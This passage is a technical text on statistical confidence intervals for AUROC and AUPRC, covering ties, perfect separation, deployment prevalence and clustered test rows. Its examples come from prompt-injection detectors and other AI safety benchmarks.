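The row bootstrap also gives a standard error close to DeLong's. If no positive ties with a negative, the variance of infinitely many stratified replicates equals the Hanley–McNeil formula with θ, Q₁ and Q₂ counted from the table, as long as the two positives in Q₁, or the two negatives in Q₂, can be the same row. For the ten rows, this gives a standard error of 0.137, against DeLong's 0.144, and the gap closes as the classes grow. Thousands of replicates therefore add almost nothing to DeLong's estimate of the standard error, but they do show how the replicates are distributed. The percentile interval for the ten rows, from 0.50 to 1.00, follows the long lower tail of the replicates, whereas DeLong's interval is symmetric and extends past 1.

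DeLong's method also uses no random draws, so it gives the same answer every time. It is the default in Stata's *roctab* command, which offers Hanley and McNeil's version as an option. DeLong's method does not account for choices made on the test rows, so the bootstrap is still necessary when the analysis includes them.

### Coverage in small samples

In *A new confidence interval based on the theory of U-statistics*, Kampf, Vogel and colleagues (2025) measured how often DeLong's 95% interval contains the true AUROC. They drew half the scores from each of two normal distributions with equal spread, and repeated this 10,000 times per setting. They used two distances between the means, which give true AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.92.

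| Rows in total | Coverage at AUROC 0.76 | Coverage at AUROC 0.92 | Mean width at AUROC 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 79% | 0.22 |
| 200 | 94% | 94% | 0.07 |
| 2,000 | 95% | 95% | 0.02 |

The shortfall is minor at 200 rows but serious at 20, where it grows as the detector improves. This is partly because DeLong's interval collapses to the single point 1 when a sample separates the classes perfectly, which happens in about 9% of samples with ten rows per class and a true AUROC of 0.92.

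Kampf and colleagues tried to improve on DeLong's method by treating the numbers of positives and negatives as random, as the plain bootstrap does. Their interval is sound in theory for large samples, where it hardly differs from DeLong's, but this doesn't guarantee good coverage on a benchmark with a few dozen rows. In a simulation with 20 rows and an AUROC of 0.92, it contained the true value in only 0.4% of samples. That simulation fixed the class sizes, which the new interval does not assume. In a second simulation with random class sizes and 20 test rows, it covered the fitted model's AUROC only 73% of the time, against 92% for DeLong's.

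A simpler fix is to compute the interval on the logit scale. The logit of an AUROC is ln(θ/(1 − θ)), which grows without limit as θ approaches 1, and its standard error is SE/(θ(1 − θ)). The researcher adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors on this scale, then converts the endpoints back. For the ten rows, this gives 0.39 to 0.97. For an AUROC of 0.90 with 20 positives and 200 negatives, the Hanley–McNeil standard error gives 0.81 to 0.99 without the transformation and 0.76 to 0.96 with it. The logit interval always stays between 0 and 1, and it extends further below the estimate than above it, as it should.

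Kottas, Kuss and Zapf (2014), in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, tested both versions with normally distributed scores. With 20 positives, 20 negatives and an AUROC of about 0.9, the untransformed interval covered the true AUROC 89% of the time. The logit interval's coverage stayed between roughly 95% and 96% across all combinations of 40, 100 and 200 rows with AUROCs of about 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The paper calls the untransformed interval the Mann–Whitney interval. Kampf and colleagues prove that it is the same as DeLong's, although the literature has compared the two as if they were different methods.

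Kottas and colleagues also proposed an interval for readers who know only the AUROC and the total number of rows, n:

AUROC ± 1.96 × √(AUROC × (1 − AUROC) / (0.75n − 1)).

With equal classes, this interval did nearly as well as the logit interval. With a 9-to-1 class ratio, its median coverage fell to 76%, while the logit interval's dropped only slightly below 95%. The scarcer-class result predicts this failure, because a formula that uses only the total number of rows treats 20 positives among 200 rows as if there were 100. For a small benchmark with overlapping classes, the logit version of DeLong's interval has the best test results of the methods covered here.

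### Perfect separation

If every positive outranks every negative, the bootstrap and the other standard methods all fail. The bootstrap percentile interval contains only the value 1. DeLong's components are all 1, so their variance is zero. The Hanley–McNeil formula also gives a variance of zero, and a logit-based interval can't be computed because the logit of 1 is undefined. André and colleagues point out that an interval that shrinks to a point is misleading because it hides the uncertainty about unseen data.

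A detector can score an AUROC of 1 on a benchmark when its true AUROC is well below 1. Suppose a detector ranks one kind of attack below every negative and all other attacks above every negative, and that this kind makes up 10% of the positives in the population. Its true AUROC is 0.90. A benchmark with 20 positives has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of containing no attacks of this kind, in which case the detector scores 1.000. Adding negatives does not change this probability, but with 200 positives it is less than one in a billion.

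The same reasoning gives a rough lower limit to report with a perfect score. If attacks of the missed kind made up 14% of the population, a sample of 20 positives would contain none of them 5% of the time, so 20 perfectly ranked positives are compatible with an AUROC of about 0.86. With 200 positives, the limit is 0.985. These limits cover only one kind of failure, and a benchmark with few negatives needs the same calculation for its negatives.

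Some published intervals do return a range at an AUROC of 1, but the range can be too narrow. Kottas and colleagues list one of these, the Wilson interval, which is a standard method for proportions. Its lower end is 0.91 with 40 rows in total, but 0.9998 with 20 positives and 20,000 negatives, which is far too high for a result that depends on 20 positives. Their own interval with a continuity correction has a lower end of 1 − 1/(2n), where n is the total number of rows. For 40 rows that is 0.9875, so the interval is only 0.0125 wide.

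A smoothed bootstrap adds random noise to each resampled score, so a replicate can contain scores that are not in the table. If the noise is wide enough, some replicates contain misordered pairs and the interval no longer has zero width. Its width then depends on the amount of noise, and perfectly separated data give no basis for choosing that amount. Macskassy and colleagues tried a stronger version for bands around the whole ROC curve, fitting a normal distribution to each class's scores and drawing replicates from the fitted distributions. On artificial normal data, the bands came much closer to the intended coverage than those from ordinary resampling. On a real dataset they did not, mainly because the fitted distributions did not match the scores. The same mismatch would probably occur with guard models that give most rows a score near 0 or 1.

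### Close to the ceiling

AUROC's upper limit of 1 can distort an interval even when the detector is imperfect. In Hanley and McNeil's simulations, the estimates had a longer tail towards 0.5, and the skew grew as the true AUROC approached 1. By their rule of thumb, a symmetric interval is unsafe if fewer than about five of the equivalent separate pairs would be in the wrong order. An AUROC of 0.90 with 20 positives and 200 negatives is equivalent to 41 separate pairs, of which about four would be in the wrong order, so a symmetric interval is unsafe. For the brain scans the number is ten, which satisfies the rule, but the symmetric interval of 0.845 to 0.965 still differs visibly from an asymmetric one of 0.824 to 0.951.

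Shire and Kim report bootstrap intervals from 10,000 resamples for several metrics in PIDS-Bench, their benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, but omit them for AUROC. They explain that their two fine-tuned detectors score so close to 1 that the bootstrap becomes unreliable. Instead, they report AUROC with its standard deviation over five training seeds, which is 0.9983 ± 0.0004 for the better detector.

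The concern is legitimate, but it is less pressing for a test set this large. The set has 2,070 injections and 1,848 benign prompts, so an AUROC of 0.9983 means that about 6,500 injection–benign pairs are in the wrong order. These errors come from more than one or two unusual rows, since the detector misses 1.6% of the injections, or about 33 rows, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.0006, and so an interval of roughly 0.997 to 0.9995. A percentile or logit interval would probably have been good enough.

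The spread between seeds also leaves out the uncertainty from a finite test set, as Shire and Kim note elsewhere in the paper. Their simplest detector, a logistic regression on word frequencies, reaches the same solution with every seed, so its spread is zero and its AUROC of 0.9941 has no margin. They ran two released detectors only once, and these have no AUROC interval either, although one of them scores 0.871, far from the ceiling.

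### Coarse scores and ties

A language model that rates suspicion from 1 to 10 can give only ten different scores, so many positives tie with negatives. Hanley and McNeil's scan reader, with five ratings, had the same problem:

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal scans | 33 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| Abnormal scans | 3 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 33 |

Of the 2,958 pairs, 310 are ties, more than a third of them at rating 4. Counting each tie as one half gives the AUROC of 0.893. Counting ties as errors gives 0.841, and counting them as successes gives 0.946. Either mistake shifts the AUROC by more than its standard error of 0.032, and neither can be detected from the interval, because the same code runs on every replicate. The mistake often comes from sorting the rows by score and going through them one at a time. If the file lists the positives first, the sort may leave them ahead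 of the negatives they tie with.

Ties do little harm to the interval if they are counted correctly. When Kottas and colleagues grouped their normally distributed scores into five categories, the median coverage of the logit interval moved only from 95.3% to 95.4%, though coverage varied more between settings. Adding noise to break the ties has no benefit. If the noise is too small to reorder different ratings, it breaks each tie at random, which leaves the AUROC unchanged on average but makes it slightly more variable.

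Coarse ratings tend to lower the AUROC itself, because the rater may have had a slight suspicion in the right direction about a tied pair that the scale could not express. Hanley and McNeil obtained 0.893 from the raw counts and 0.911 from a smooth ROC curve fitted to the same ratings. An operator who will use the judge's ratings from 1 to 10 needs the AUROC of those ratings, ties included, whereas the smooth curve describes a hypothetical judge with a finer scale.

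The finer scale is often available directly. For example, the Yes-or-No probabilities that Liu took from the judges can separate two inputs that would both receive an 8. Rounding can remove this detail. A guard model that stores its probabilities to two decimal places records both 0.996 and 0.999 as 1.00. Saving the unrounded scores, or the raw outputs before they are converted to probabilities, avoids ties created by rounding.

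## Intervals for AUPRC

AUROC has a simple standard error because it is an average of one component per row. AUPRC does not split up this way because each row affects the precision at every positive ranked below it. A row near the top therefore affects almost the whole sum.

Suppose a benchmark has 20 positives and 180 negatives, and a detector ranks them perfectly except for one negative at the very top. AUROC is 0.994, but AP is 0.868 because the precisions at the positives are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 20/21. About 37% of stratified replicates leave out the top negative, and their AP is exactly 1. Another 37% contain it once and have an AP of about 0.88 (slightly above 0.868, because copies of a positive share a threshold). The remaining 26% contain it at least twice, and their AP averages 0.80 or less. The 95% percentile interval runs from roughly 0.7 to 1.0, and nearly all of that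 width comes from a single row, though each extra copy of that row lowers AUROC by only 0.006.

A symmetric interval describes such replicates poorly. Hughes-Oliver (2018), in *Population and Empirical PR Curves for Assessment of Ranking Algorithms*, finds that a normal approximation can fit individual points on the precision-recall curve well if the scores are continuous and there are enough rows. The number of rows needed depends heavily on the score distributions, the class imbalance and the position on the curve.

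### Three ways to measure the area

A benchmark gives a set of precision-recall points, and the area depends on how the software joins them. AP uses steps, while the trapezoidal rule uses straight lines. Davis and Goadrich (2006) explain in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* that straight lines are correct for an ROC curve but not for a precision-recall curve. An operator can achieve any point on the line between two ROC points by choosing at random between their thresholds for each input. The true-positive and false-positive rates then change in proportion to how often she uses each threshold, but precision does not, because its denominator, the number of flagged rows, also changes.

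Davis and Goadrich interpolate the counts of true and false positives instead of precision itself. In their example, with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, one threshold flags 5 positives and 5 negatives, and a lower one flags 10 positives and 30 negatives. Between the two, each extra positive brings five extra negatives. At a recall of 0.40, the detector has flagged 8 positives and 20 negatives, so precision is 0.286, whereas a straight line gives 0.35. The error can be much larger when the points are far apart. On a dataset with 433 positives and 56,164 negatives, a curve with a single point at recall 0.02 and precision 1 has an area of 0.031 with the correct interpolation and 0.50 with straight lines.

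Detectors with fine-grained scores produce many closely spaced points on the precision-recall curve, so the choice of method makes little difference except at the top of the ranking. The choice matters much more for a judge with only a few possible ratings, or a guard model that outputs only yes or no. The table compares the methods on Hanley and McNeil's five-point brain scan ratings and on a yes-or-no guard model with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, where 10% of rows are positive. The trapezoidal calculation starts the curve at precision 1.

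| Scores | AP | Davis–Goadrich | Trapezoidal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, five ratings | 0.858 | 0.880 | 0.902 |
| Guard model, yes or no | 0.532 | 0.553 | 0.730 |

Published software differs by about as much. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, examined ten tools that they estimate more than 3,000 studies have used. They used all ten to score one classifier, which labelled each of 836,148 blood cells as belonging to a certain type or not. The tools gave six different AUPRC values between 0.416 and 0.684. Row-sampling variability is negligible with so many cells, so a bootstrap interval around any of the six values would have been very narrow and excluded the other five.

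The tool used to compute AUPRC can also change which detector ranks first. In a contest to predict a complication of pregnancy, one of the 13 teams came first in three of the calculations and last in seven. Some of the discrepancies arise because some tools treat tied scores as distinct, in the order of the rows in the file, or always start the curve at precision 1. Most of the tools agreed on AUROC.

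Chen and colleagues recommend naming the tool, its version and its method, and avoiding straight-line interpolation. They found no problem with AP in scikit-learn, but two problems with the trapezoidal area. Hughes-Oliver shows that when the positives' scores are discrete, the empirical precision-recall curve need not converge to the population curve, even as the number of test rows grows.

The Davis–Goadrich area also has an exact formula, which the original publication misprinted. Between two neighbouring points, precision at recall r is r/(ar + b), with constants a and b that depend on the two points. The area from r₁ to r₂ is the difference between the values of

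[ar − b ln(ar + b)] / a²

at r₂ and r₁. In *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, the paper that gives the formula, a and b are the wrong way round. Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Erratum to: Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, corrected this and noted that it does not affect their proof. It does affect anyone who copies the printed version into code. For the two thresholds in Davis and Goadrich's example, a is 6 and b is −1. The corrected formula gives an area of 0.080 between them, and the misprinted one gives 0.017. AP and the intervals below do not use this formula.

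### Why small samples give high values

AP reads precision only at the positives, and each positive is itself among the rows flagged at its own threshold. This pushes precision up, most of all near the top, where few rows are flagged. For a random ranking, the size of the effect can be calculated exactly. With P positives among T rows, a positive at rank r has an expected precision of

[1 + (r − 1)(P − 1)/(T − 1)] / r.

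In a random ranking, a positive is equally likely to be at any rank, so the expected AP is the expected precision at a positive's rank, averaged over all ranks. For 20 positives among 200 rows, it is 0.122, compared with a prevalence of 0.10. For 10 positives among 1,000 rows, it is 0.016, compared with 0.010. A detector that scores 0.016 on the second benchmark does no better than a random ranking does on average.

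The size of the bias for a useful detector depends on its score distributions. Boyd, Eng and Page (2013), in *Area under the Precision-Recall Curve*, measured it by drawing scores from known distributions, for which they could calculate the true AUPRC. They used three pairs of distributions:

- normal scores with equal spread and means one standard deviation apart;
- scores between 0 and 1 from two mirror-image beta distributions, as a detector's probabilities might be;
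- negatives spread evenly from 0 to 1 and positives from 0.5 to 1.5, so that half of the positives outscore every negative.

They compared eight estimators on these data: AP, two trapezoidal rules, four versions of the Davis–Goadrich interpolation, and a method that fits a normal distribution to each class. With 10 positives among 100 rows, most of the estimators were too high on average, a few were too low, and none was best for all three pairs. Most approached the true value as the number of rows grew. The version that interpolates only between the best points on the ROC curve was still too high at 10,000 rows, probably because it uses the test results to choose those points. The normal fit worked very well on normal scores but converged to the wrong value for the other two pairs.

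Boyd and colleagues kept three estimators for their tests of intervals: AP, the "lower" trapezoidal rule, and an interpolation through the median precision at each recall. The lower trapezoidal rule is less optimistic than the usual one because it starts each line from the lowest precision observed at a given recall.

### Coverage of the bootstrap and two formulas

Boyd and colleagues then tested four kinds of 95% interval, with 10% positives and 10,000 simulated datasets per setting.

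| Interval | Construction | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Percentile interval from 1,000 stratified replicates | Tends to be below 95%, rising towards it as the dataset grows |
| Cross-validation | Split the rows into ten parts, compute AUPRC on each, use the mean and variance of the ten values | Below 75% in some settings, and in some cases still too low at 10,000 rows |
| Binomial | Formula below | Above 95% |
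| Logit | Formula below, on the logit scale | Above 95% |

The bootstrap intervals had low coverage mainly because they were off-center. Their widths were close to ideal or slightly too narrow. A replicate contains only about 63% of the distinct rows, so its AUPRC has the bias of a smaller dataset. The estimate from the full table is already slightly biased, and the replicates are biased further in the same direction. Cross-validation makes this much worse, because each of the ten parts of a 200-row table has only about two positives.

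This supports the suspicion of André and colleagues that upward bias in AP lowered the coverage of their intervals for macro-averaged AP.

The binomial interval treats AUPRC as if it were a proportion observed in P independent trials, where P is the number of positives:

AUPRC ± 1.96 × √(AUPRC × (1 − AUPRC) / P).

The logit interval uses the same transformation as for AUROC, with a standard error of 1/√(P × AUPRC × (1 − AUPRC)) on the logit scale. For an AUPRC of 0.80 with 20 positives, the binomial interval runs from 0.62 to 0.98 and the logit interval from 0.57 to 0.92. With 200 positives, the logit interval runs from 0.74 to 0.85. Boyd and colleagues recommend either method, and *Precision–Recall Curves*, a manual page for the statistics program MedCalc, documents the logit version as the program's standard interval.

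These formulas contain no term for the number of negatives. If a benchmark had a million positives and ten negatives, they would give an almost zero-width interval, even though the precision at every threshold would depend on where those ten negatives happened to rank. Boyd and colleagues could not have seen this weakness in their simulations, which used nine negatives for every positive. Many safety benchmarks are far from that ratio.

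Akinrele and Gowda's word-frequency classifier, for example, has an AUPRC of 0.954 on a test set of 109 attacks and 40 benign prompts. The logit formula gives a row-sampling interval of 0.89 to 0.98, which is a reasonable first guess but may be too narrow with so few benign prompts. A stratified bootstrap of the stored scores would account for the small number of benign prompts, but it would have the bias described above. If the two intervals differ noticeably, the wider one is safer.

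As with AUROC, neither formula helps when a detector ranks every row correctly. There is also some evidence for model-based intervals. Sahiner, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-parametric estimation of the area under the precision-recall curve*, conclude that intervals from a semi-parametric binormal model can be at least as accurate as the alternatives they tried, even when the scores are not normal. The model assumes only that some rescaling of the scores would make both classes normal, a weaker assumption than that of the normal fit that failed for Boyd and colleagues.

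### What stratification changes

Boyd and colleagues recommend the stratified bootstrap for AUPRC because it keeps prevalence the same in every replicate. If a benchmark has 20 positives among 200 rows, about 95% of plain bootstrap replicates contain between 12 and 28 positives, so prevalence varies from 6% to 14%. AP then varies because both the ranking and the prevalence differ between replicates.

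The exponential score distributions from the Hanley–McNeil formula can isolate the second effect. For a detector with an AUROC of 0.90, they imply that the false-positive rate is the ninth power of recall. The detector's population AUPRC is then 0.72 at a prevalence of 6%, 0.76 at 10% and 0.80 at 14%, although it ranks equally well at all three.

Variation in prevalence adds little to the width of the interval. In this example, it contributes a standard error of about 0.02. The binomial formula gives 0.095 with prevalence held fixed, and the two combine to about 0.097. More rows would not change the ratio of the two parts much, because both shrink with the square root of the number of rows.

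The stratified bootstrap estimates how AP would vary across benchmarks that each had 20 positives and 180 negatives. The plain bootstrap estimates how AP would vary across random samples of 200 rows from a source in which about 10% of rows are positive.

Neither version accounts for a deployment in which 1% of inputs are attacks. The plain bootstrap varies the prevalence, but only as much as it would vary by chance between samples from the original source.

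### From benchmark to deployment

The precision at a given threshold follows from recall, the false-positive rate (FPR) and the prevalence π:

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR).

The table applies this to a guard model with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate that screens 10,000 messages. The last column is for the exponential detector with an AUROC of 0.90.

| Prevalence | Attacks flagged | Benign messages flagged | Precision | AUPRC, exponential detector |
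|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 0.016 | 0.43 |

On a balanced benchmark, 94% of the guard model's alarms are real attacks. At a prevalence of 1%, only 14% are, even though the model's recall and false-positive rate are unchanged. Even an excellent detector has low precision when positives are rare enough. Hughes-Oliver gives the example of a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, whose precision is only 0.09 when one input in a thousand is positive.

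An interval for AUPRC is therefore valid only for the prevalence used to compute it. An interval of 0.90 to 0.94 on a balanced benchmark does not contain the same detector's AUPRC at 1% prevalence, and collecting more rows at the same balance would only narrow the interval.

A researcher who has the scores can recompute the interval for another prevalence. Boyd and colleagues' definition of AP takes the prevalence π as an input, and π can differ from the share of positives in the table. The researcher draws stratified replicates, computes recall and the false-positive rate at each positive, puts the target prevalence into the formula above, and averages the resulting precisions. This amounts to giving every negative a larger or smaller weight.

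For the benchmark with one negative at the top of the ranking, a target prevalence of 1% makes each of the 180 negatives count as 11. AP falls from 0.868 to 0.446, and the percentile interval widens from roughly 0.7 to 1.0 to roughly 0.2 to 1.0. The lower end drops far because replicates that contain the top negative several times now have very low precision. The upper end stays at 1 because many replicates leave that row out. The width of the interval shows that 180 negatives are too few to support a claim about precision at 1% prevalence.

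Akinrele and Gowda's test set would be even less informative at that prevalence, since each of its 40 benign prompts would represent about 270 benign prompts. If the detector flags one of the 40, its false-positive rate is 2.5%, which limits precision to 0.29 even if it catches every attack.

Reweighting changes only the mix of positives and negatives. It assumes that attacks in deployment have the same score distribution as attacks in the benchmark, and that the same holds for benign messages. It also needs an estimate of the deployment prevalence, which is often uncertain, so it is sensible to report results for several prevalences.

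### The dispute over imbalanced data

Whether researchers should prefer AUPRC when positives are rare depends partly on how they will use it. The best-known argument for it concerns how readers interpret a single result. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, compare two sets of 20 rows on which a classifier has 60% recall and a 40% false-positive rate. Its precision is 0.60 with 10 positives and 0.33 with 5, but its accuracy (0.60) and its point on the ROC plot are the same in both sets. They argue that readers wrongly take a low false-positive rate to mean that most positive predictions are correct, and that reporting precision directly corrects this mistake.

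Davis and Goadrich argue that when negatives are very numerous, two detectors can look alike on an ROC plot and clearly different on a precision-recall plot, because a large change in the number of false alarms barely changes the false-positive rate. The two areas can even rank detectors in opposite orders. For a dataset with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives, Davis and Goadrich construct one curve with an AUROC of 0.813 and an AUPRC of 0.514, and another with an AUROC of 0.875 and an AUPRC of 0.038. The first detector ranks more than half of the positives near the top and does badly on the rest.

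McDermott and colleagues do not dispute that AUROC and AUPRC can disagree, but they reject rare positives as a reason for choosing AUPRC. They argue that a metric for comparing models should be judged by whether it rewards the right improvements, not by whether its values look high. They recommend AUROC when the harm from errors is unknown or when misses are especially harmful, and AUPRC when false alarms are the main harm and fairness between groups is not a concern. In a search of more than 1.5 million papers, they found 424 that claimed AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. The paper most often miscited in this way favors precision-recall curves for imbalanced data but does not claim the same for the area under them.

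They also show that AUPRC can favour some groups of rows over others. In one simulation, 5% of one group and 1% of another were positive. At each step, an algorithm tried 15 small random reorderings of the scores and kept the best. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking within both groups, while selecting by AUPRC improved it in the 5% group and worsened it in the 1% group. The corresponding theorem assumes that the scores are calibrated in the low-prevalence group. Tests on four real datasets gave mixed results where the groups' prevalences were similar.

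A benchmark that pools several sources of attacks could have this problem. If injections are common among its emails and rare among its code files, choosing a detector by pooled AUPRC may favour improvements on emails. The effect is probably weak when prevalences are as close as in Liu's three sets, where they range from 0.28 to 0.67. Computing AUPRC separately for each source would reveal the effect.

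The argument from precision is weaker for safety benchmarks because most benchmark builders choose the class proportions themselves. Saito and Rehmsmeier say that test data should ideally have the same class proportions as the population, and only then does precision on the test set predict precision in use. If a benchmark has 50% attacks but attacks make up 1% of traffic, its AUPRC is computed from precisions that no operator will see, so it loses the main advantage claimed for AUPRC. AUROC does not depend on prevalence and is usually easier to estimate. With 20 positives and about nine or ten times as many negatives, the exponential detector's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.047, about half the 0.095 that the binomial formula gives for its AUPRC. AUPRC is still worth reporting where false alarms are the main concern, if the researcher computes it for a realistic prevalence and states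 that prevalence.

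## Test rows that are not independent

The intervals described so far treat the test rows as independent draws from a population. Few benchmark builders collect rows that way. Good attacks take work to write, so builders reuse them across rows, and rows that share material tend to get similar scores.

### How benchmarks produce related rows

Reuse usually takes one of these forms:

- The builder writes one request and rewords it several times. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a benchmark for defences against social engineering, has 20 scenario families, each with structural and surface variants.
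- The builder applies one attack template to many tasks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that benchmark prompts come from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families.
- The builder makes harmful and benign versions of the same material, as in the matched safe and unsafe pairs of *SameFact* (2026). Even the pairs can overlap. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), which tests judges on agent runs, one clean run can be the benign half of several pairs, each with a different planted fault.
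- One agent run supplies many rows, one for each step. Every step depends on the agent's earlier outputs, and Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, found that errors at different steps of a run are linked.

A group of rows related in one of these ways is a cluster.

### The design effect

Suppose a benchmark has 20 harmful requests with ten paraphrases each. The row bootstrap resamples the 200 rows as if they were separate requests. A given request disappears from a replicate only if the draw misses all ten of its paraphrases, which happens about once in 28,500 replicates. But another benchmark built in the same way would contain 20 different requests. The replicates therefore vary less than such benchmarks would, and the interval is too narrow.

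For a mean, a short formula gives the size of the error. Recall is a mean if each positive counts as 1 when the detector flags it and 0 when it does not. Let these values have variance σ², and let any two rows in the same cluster have correlation ρ. The sum over a cluster of m rows then has variance σ²(m + m(m − 1)ρ), compared with σ²m for independent rows. The variance of the mean grows by the ratio of the two, which is the design effect:

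design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The intraclass correlation ρ is the share of total variance that lies between clusters. The interval's width grows with the square root of the design effect. The effective sample size is the number of rows divided by the design effect. The table shows the results for a detector that flags 80% of the 200 paraphrases.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective rows | Row-level interval too narrow by a factor of | Corrected 95% interval | True coverage of the row-level interval |
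|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 1 | 0.74 to 0.86 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 105 | 1.4 | 0.72 to 0.88 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 36 | 2.3 | 0.67 to 0.93 | 60% |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 3.2 | 0.62 to 0.98 | 46% |

Writing more than ten paraphrases per request barely increases the effective sample size. With 20 requests and ρ = 0.5, it is 36 at ten paraphrases per request and can never exceed 20/0.5 = 40. Adding ten more requests with ten paraphrases each would raise it to 55.

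Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, made the case for this correction in language-model evaluations. Miller's clustered standard error does not require a value for ρ. It starts from the ordinary squared standard error and adds

(1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where s is a question's score, n is the number of questions, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same cluster. If a model tends to get such questions right or wrong together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error rises. Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on two reading-comprehension tests, DROP and RACE-H, and a multilingual mathematics test, MGSM.

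| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

MGSM has the same structure as the paraphrase example, with 250 problems that each appear in ten languages. Its ratio of 1.88 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.28.

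The correlation can be much higher when a program generates the variants. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance advice, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule and a mean correlation (ρ) of 0.896. The design effect is about 40, so its thousands of questions carry as much information as roughly 130 independent ones. At an accuracy of 75%, accounting for this correlation widens the margin of error from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

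Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions. Safety documents rarely give readers enough information to make the correction themselves. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found none that reported how the test items depended on one another.

### Why the formula is only a guide for AUROC

AUROC is not a mean of independent row values, but DeLong's components make it behave much like one. A row's component is the share of the other class that it is ranked correctly against. With P positives, N negatives and K clusters, the clustered standard error adds up the components' deviations within each cluster before squaring:

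T = Σ (component − AUROC)/P over the cluster's positives + Σ (component − AUROC)/N over its negatives,

SE² ≈ K/(K − 1) × ΣT² over all clusters.

The relevant ρ is therefore the correlation between components, not between raw scores, and it can differ between positives and negatives. Suppose the positives are the 20 requests with ten paraphrases each, and the negatives are 200 unrelated benign prompts. At an AUROC of 0.90, with normal scores of equal spread, the row-level standard error is 0.015. If ρ is 0.5 among the positives' components, the correct standard error is 0.027, which is 1.8 times as large. This ratio is smaller than the 2.3 given by the design effect for a mean, because only half of the row-level variance comes from the positives. If ρ is 1, the standard error is 0.035, the same as for 20 single positives and 200 negatives.

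Clusters that contain both classes can have the opposite effect. A request about explosives may raise a guard model's score whether it comes from a bomb-maker or a mining student. A benchmark with many such topics would have higher scores in both classes, and its AUROC would change little. A high score raises a positive's component and lowers a negative's, so the two deviations partly cancel. With 200 matched pairs and a correlation of −0.5 between the components in each pair, accounting for the pairing lowers the standard error from 0.015 to about 0.011. A row-level interval would be 1.4 times as wide as it should be.

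If each cluster has at most m rows, correlations within clusters can increase the standard error by a factor of at most about √m. The injection transcripts of Pramod and colleagues come in groups of about three, so ignoring those groups could make an interval too narrow by a factor of at most about 1.7.

### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap avoids estimating ρ by resampling whole clusters. Otherwise it works like the row bootstrap.

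1. Give every row a cluster label, based on how the benchmark was made and not on the detector's scores.
2. Draw K clusters with replacement from the K clusters in the benchmark.
3. Put every row of each drawn cluster into the replicate. A cluster drawn twice contributes all its rows twice.
4. Compute the metric once on all the rows in the replicate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 and read off the interval as for single rows.

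Any given request in the paraphrase example is now missing from 36% of replicates, the same rate as for a single row in a benchmark of 20 rows. Step 4 matters because AUROC compares positives with negatives from other clusters. Averaging one AUROC per cluster would leave out those comparisons, and a cluster with only one class has no AUROC.

Medical researchers often resample patients for the same reason. *Masked complex non-decimated wavelet features for patient-level classification of contrast-enhanced mammography* (2026) notes that images from one patient share anatomy, acquisition geometry and pathology. For agents, the natural cluster is often the trajectory. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) scores individual steps but resamples whole trajectories. It reports an AUC of 0.707 for a language-model evaluator, with an interval from 0.652 to 0.762. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) also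 resamples its 20 test trajectories.

Resampling clusters of unequal size makes the number of rows vary between replicates. If each cluster contains only one class, drawing positive and negative clusters separately fixes the number of clusters per class, but not the number of rows. A replicate can still lack the rows that a metric needs. *Beyond Detection* omits such replicates and reports a metric as undefined if the original data contain no eligible rows.

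Resampling clusters probably worsens the upward bias in AUPRC that Boyd and colleagues found in bootstrap replicates. A replicate drawn from 20 clusters contains only about 13 of them on average, and each repeated cluster duplicates its high-ranking positives.

The method needs a stored result for every row. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) kept only overall rates for some sets of 670 answers generated from 52 prompts, so for those sets it used a formula for proportions with a sample size of 52. This choice is cautious because it in effect assumes that answers to the same prompt add no information beyond the first.

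### Choosing what to resample

When groups of rows are nested, the bootstrap should usually resample the largest groups whose rows share material. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) resamples whole scenarios because several probes and paraphrases use the same scenario and the same captured model state. Resampling paraphrase groups instead would treat two groups from the same scenario as independent.

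Templates and tasks are harder to handle because neither is nested in the other. Suppose a builder combines each of ten attack templates with each of 50 tasks to make 500 attacks. A detector catches every attack from eight templates and none from the other two, so its recall is 0.80.

| What the bootstrap resamples | 95% percentile interval for recall |
|---|---|
| 500 single rows | 0.76 to 0.83 |
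| 50 tasks, each with all ten templates | 0.80 to 0.80 |
| 10 templates, each with all 50 tasks | 0.50 to 1.00 |

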